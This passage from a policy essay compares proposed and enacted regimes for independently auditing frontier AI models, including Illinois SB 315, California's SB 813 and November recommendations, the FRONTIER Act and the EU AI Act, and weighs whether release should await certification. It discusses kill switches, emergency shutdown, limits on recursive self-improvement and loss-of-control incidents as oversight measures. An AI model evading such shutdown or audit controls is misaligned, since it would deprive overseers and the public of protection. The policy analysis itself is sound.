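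The revisions would also protect stronger state laws. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new audit requirements on AI developers, and the sponsors had SB 315 in mind. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the ban would take effect at once, while the market for IVOs would take years to build. The bill's timetable supports the complaint, because the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and no developer would need an IVO until a year after the first suitable one had a licence. If the rules took the full 180 days, the first adequacy review would be at least 18 months away.

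### What California may do next

California's new laws on auditors and IVOs, AB 1405 and SB 813, don't make any developer undergo an audit. Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, asked for advice on going further. It gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to consider four possible changes:

- placing IVOs inside the laboratories of large frontier developers for periodic audits,
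- having independent bodies verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that developers file,
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an IVO would check regularly,
- widening the definition of a reportable incident to include more losses of control.

Four outside experts advised the agency. One was Gillian Hadfield, whose proposal for licensed private regulators helped to inspire IVOs.

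Newsom's office announced the recommendations on 18 November in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The baseline would restore a common standard for IVOs to apply, which the legislature had removed from SB 813. Officials could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, and order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

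CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California would license auditors and could revoke their licences if they lost their independence or technical expertise. The state would also consider assigning auditors to evaluations itself, instead of letting developers hire them. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and show that they could shut down their models.

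The recommendation to fund CalCompute, a public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors seems likely to work against the other recommendations. If the law sets a minimum audit, companies will pay the surcharge on that, but the surcharge would make any further, voluntary audit more expensive. A levy on developers' revenue would avoid this problem.

None of these recommendations is law. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and a new governor, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign them.

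Independent evaluation also has support outside the places that are writing laws. Nearly 30 countries back the international statement calling for it, but the statement does not require any developer to give an evaluator access.

### From a bad finding to a consequence

The table compares what happens when an auditor reports a serious fault. For bills and recommendations, it shows what would happen if they became law as they stood in 2026.

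| Regime | Status | What follows a bad finding | Can it block release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's 2023 brief | Proposal | The auditor withholds the certificate | Yes, by default |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from 2028 | Publication; fines if the developer broke the law | No |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; the code is voluntary | The developer should reduce the risk; the Commission can order it to, and can fine it | No prior approval, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
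| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill | A report to the government, a response from the developer and publication | Only through an emergency order |
| California's SB 813 | Law; audits voluntary | The audit may become evidence in a lawsuit | No |
| California's November recommendations | Not yet a bill | Compulsory standards; shutdown in an emergency | In an emergency |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | A committee of the company's board receives the report | Only if the company decides to |
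| New York City's Local Law 144 | Law | Publication | Not because of a bad result |

No American law in the table adopts the 2023 brief's proposal to make the release of a frontier model depend on a favourable audit. China comes closer. Since 2023, companies there have had to carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many generative AI services to the public, which in practice works much like a licence. But the assessment mostly covers the content a system may produce, and officials, not independent auditors, approve the service.

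Some American proposals would also require checks before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would make developers submit their most powerful models for government testing before putting them on the market, a weaker condition than having to pass the tests. Under Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan for federal AI charters, high-risk systems would be tested in isolated government facilities before release, and inspectors could order emergency shutdowns.

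Fines matter less to a rich company than their size suggests. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so the FRONTIER Act's ordinary maximum of $1 million a day for one violation would take less than 2% of its revenue. The European maximum for the same company would be $600 million, equal to 600 days of the American fine. Breaking an emergency order would matter more, since it could cost the company $10 million a day and expose executives to prosecution.

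Publicity about a failed audit can hurt a developer more than a small fine, but only if the people who read about it have some power over the company. A hospital can stop buying from a developer whose safeguards failed, and an insurer can raise its premium. People who might die in a pandemic can't do either. Liability covers some harms that customers ignore, but a court can't compensate victims if a catastrophe bankrupts the developer or kills the people who would have sued.

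Losing a certificate has consequences only if the law or customers require one. Under the Future of Life Institute's brief, the law would require it. In a voluntary scheme, the loss matters if hospitals, banks or government departments refuse to buy uncertified models, which they will do only if they trust the certificate.

### Should release wait for a certificate?

The best reason to require a check before release is that some mistakes can't be undone. If a company publishes a model's weights and an auditor finds a month later that the model helps people make weapons, neither a fine nor a recall order will retrieve the copies. The developer also has a strong reason to cooperate with auditors while its launch depends on them.

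Requiring a certificate before release would also bind every competitor, so a careful company would lose less by waiting. OpenAI chose to drop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but a company that holds back a product on its own may lose customers to a less cautious rival.

The first problem with auditing every release is delay. Suppose twelve developers each release four models a year, and each audit occupies one team for two months. Completing all 48 audits would take eight teams working without a break. Five teams could complete only 30, so the backlog would grow by 18 models a year. Some of the delayed releases would fix security holes in models already in use. A legislature could exempt small changes, but someone would have to decide which changes count as small.

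Pressure to clear the queue of models would push auditors toward questions they can answer quickly, such as whether the company has a written incident plan. Developers would learn which questions to expect and prepare the documents, which might leave them less time for dangers the questions don't cover.

The standards aren't ready either. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI acknowledges that developers' models are already going through government cyber tests before the federal framework for those tests is complete. Using an unfinished test is tolerable when the result informs a decision, but it would be harder to defend if the test could keep a product off the market, and the developer would probably challenge it in court.

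False reassurance, one of Newsom's objections to SB 1047, can do harm even if the audits are fairly good. Suppose 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and auditors catch seven of them. Three dangerous models then reach the public with a certificate, instead of ten without one. That is a large improvement if people stay as cautious as before, but if the certificate led them to rely on each model more than 3.3 times as heavily, the three could do more harm than the ten would have done. Customers probably wouldn't become that careless about a chatbot, but a company deciding whether to let an AI agent run its network might.

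A check at release would also come too late to prevent incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an internal evaluation. To prevent those, a legislature would need to require a check before risky internal use or give inspectors the power to stop it.

These objections rule out certifying every new model, but not certifying the few that are clearly more capable than anything already available. A certificate should also state only what auditors can show with current methods, for example that the developer fixed every serious fault the auditors found in 200 hours of attacks.

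Competition law offers a middle course. Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the government and then usually wait 30 days, during which officials can ask for more information or sue to stop the deal. If nobody objects, the merger can go ahead. An AI developer could similarly file an independent audit 30 days before releasing a much more capable model. This filing requirement would stop a release only if officials understood the audit and acted in time. A busy or timid regulator would therefore let dangerous models through, whereas under the Future of Life Institute's scheme it would hold back harmless ones.
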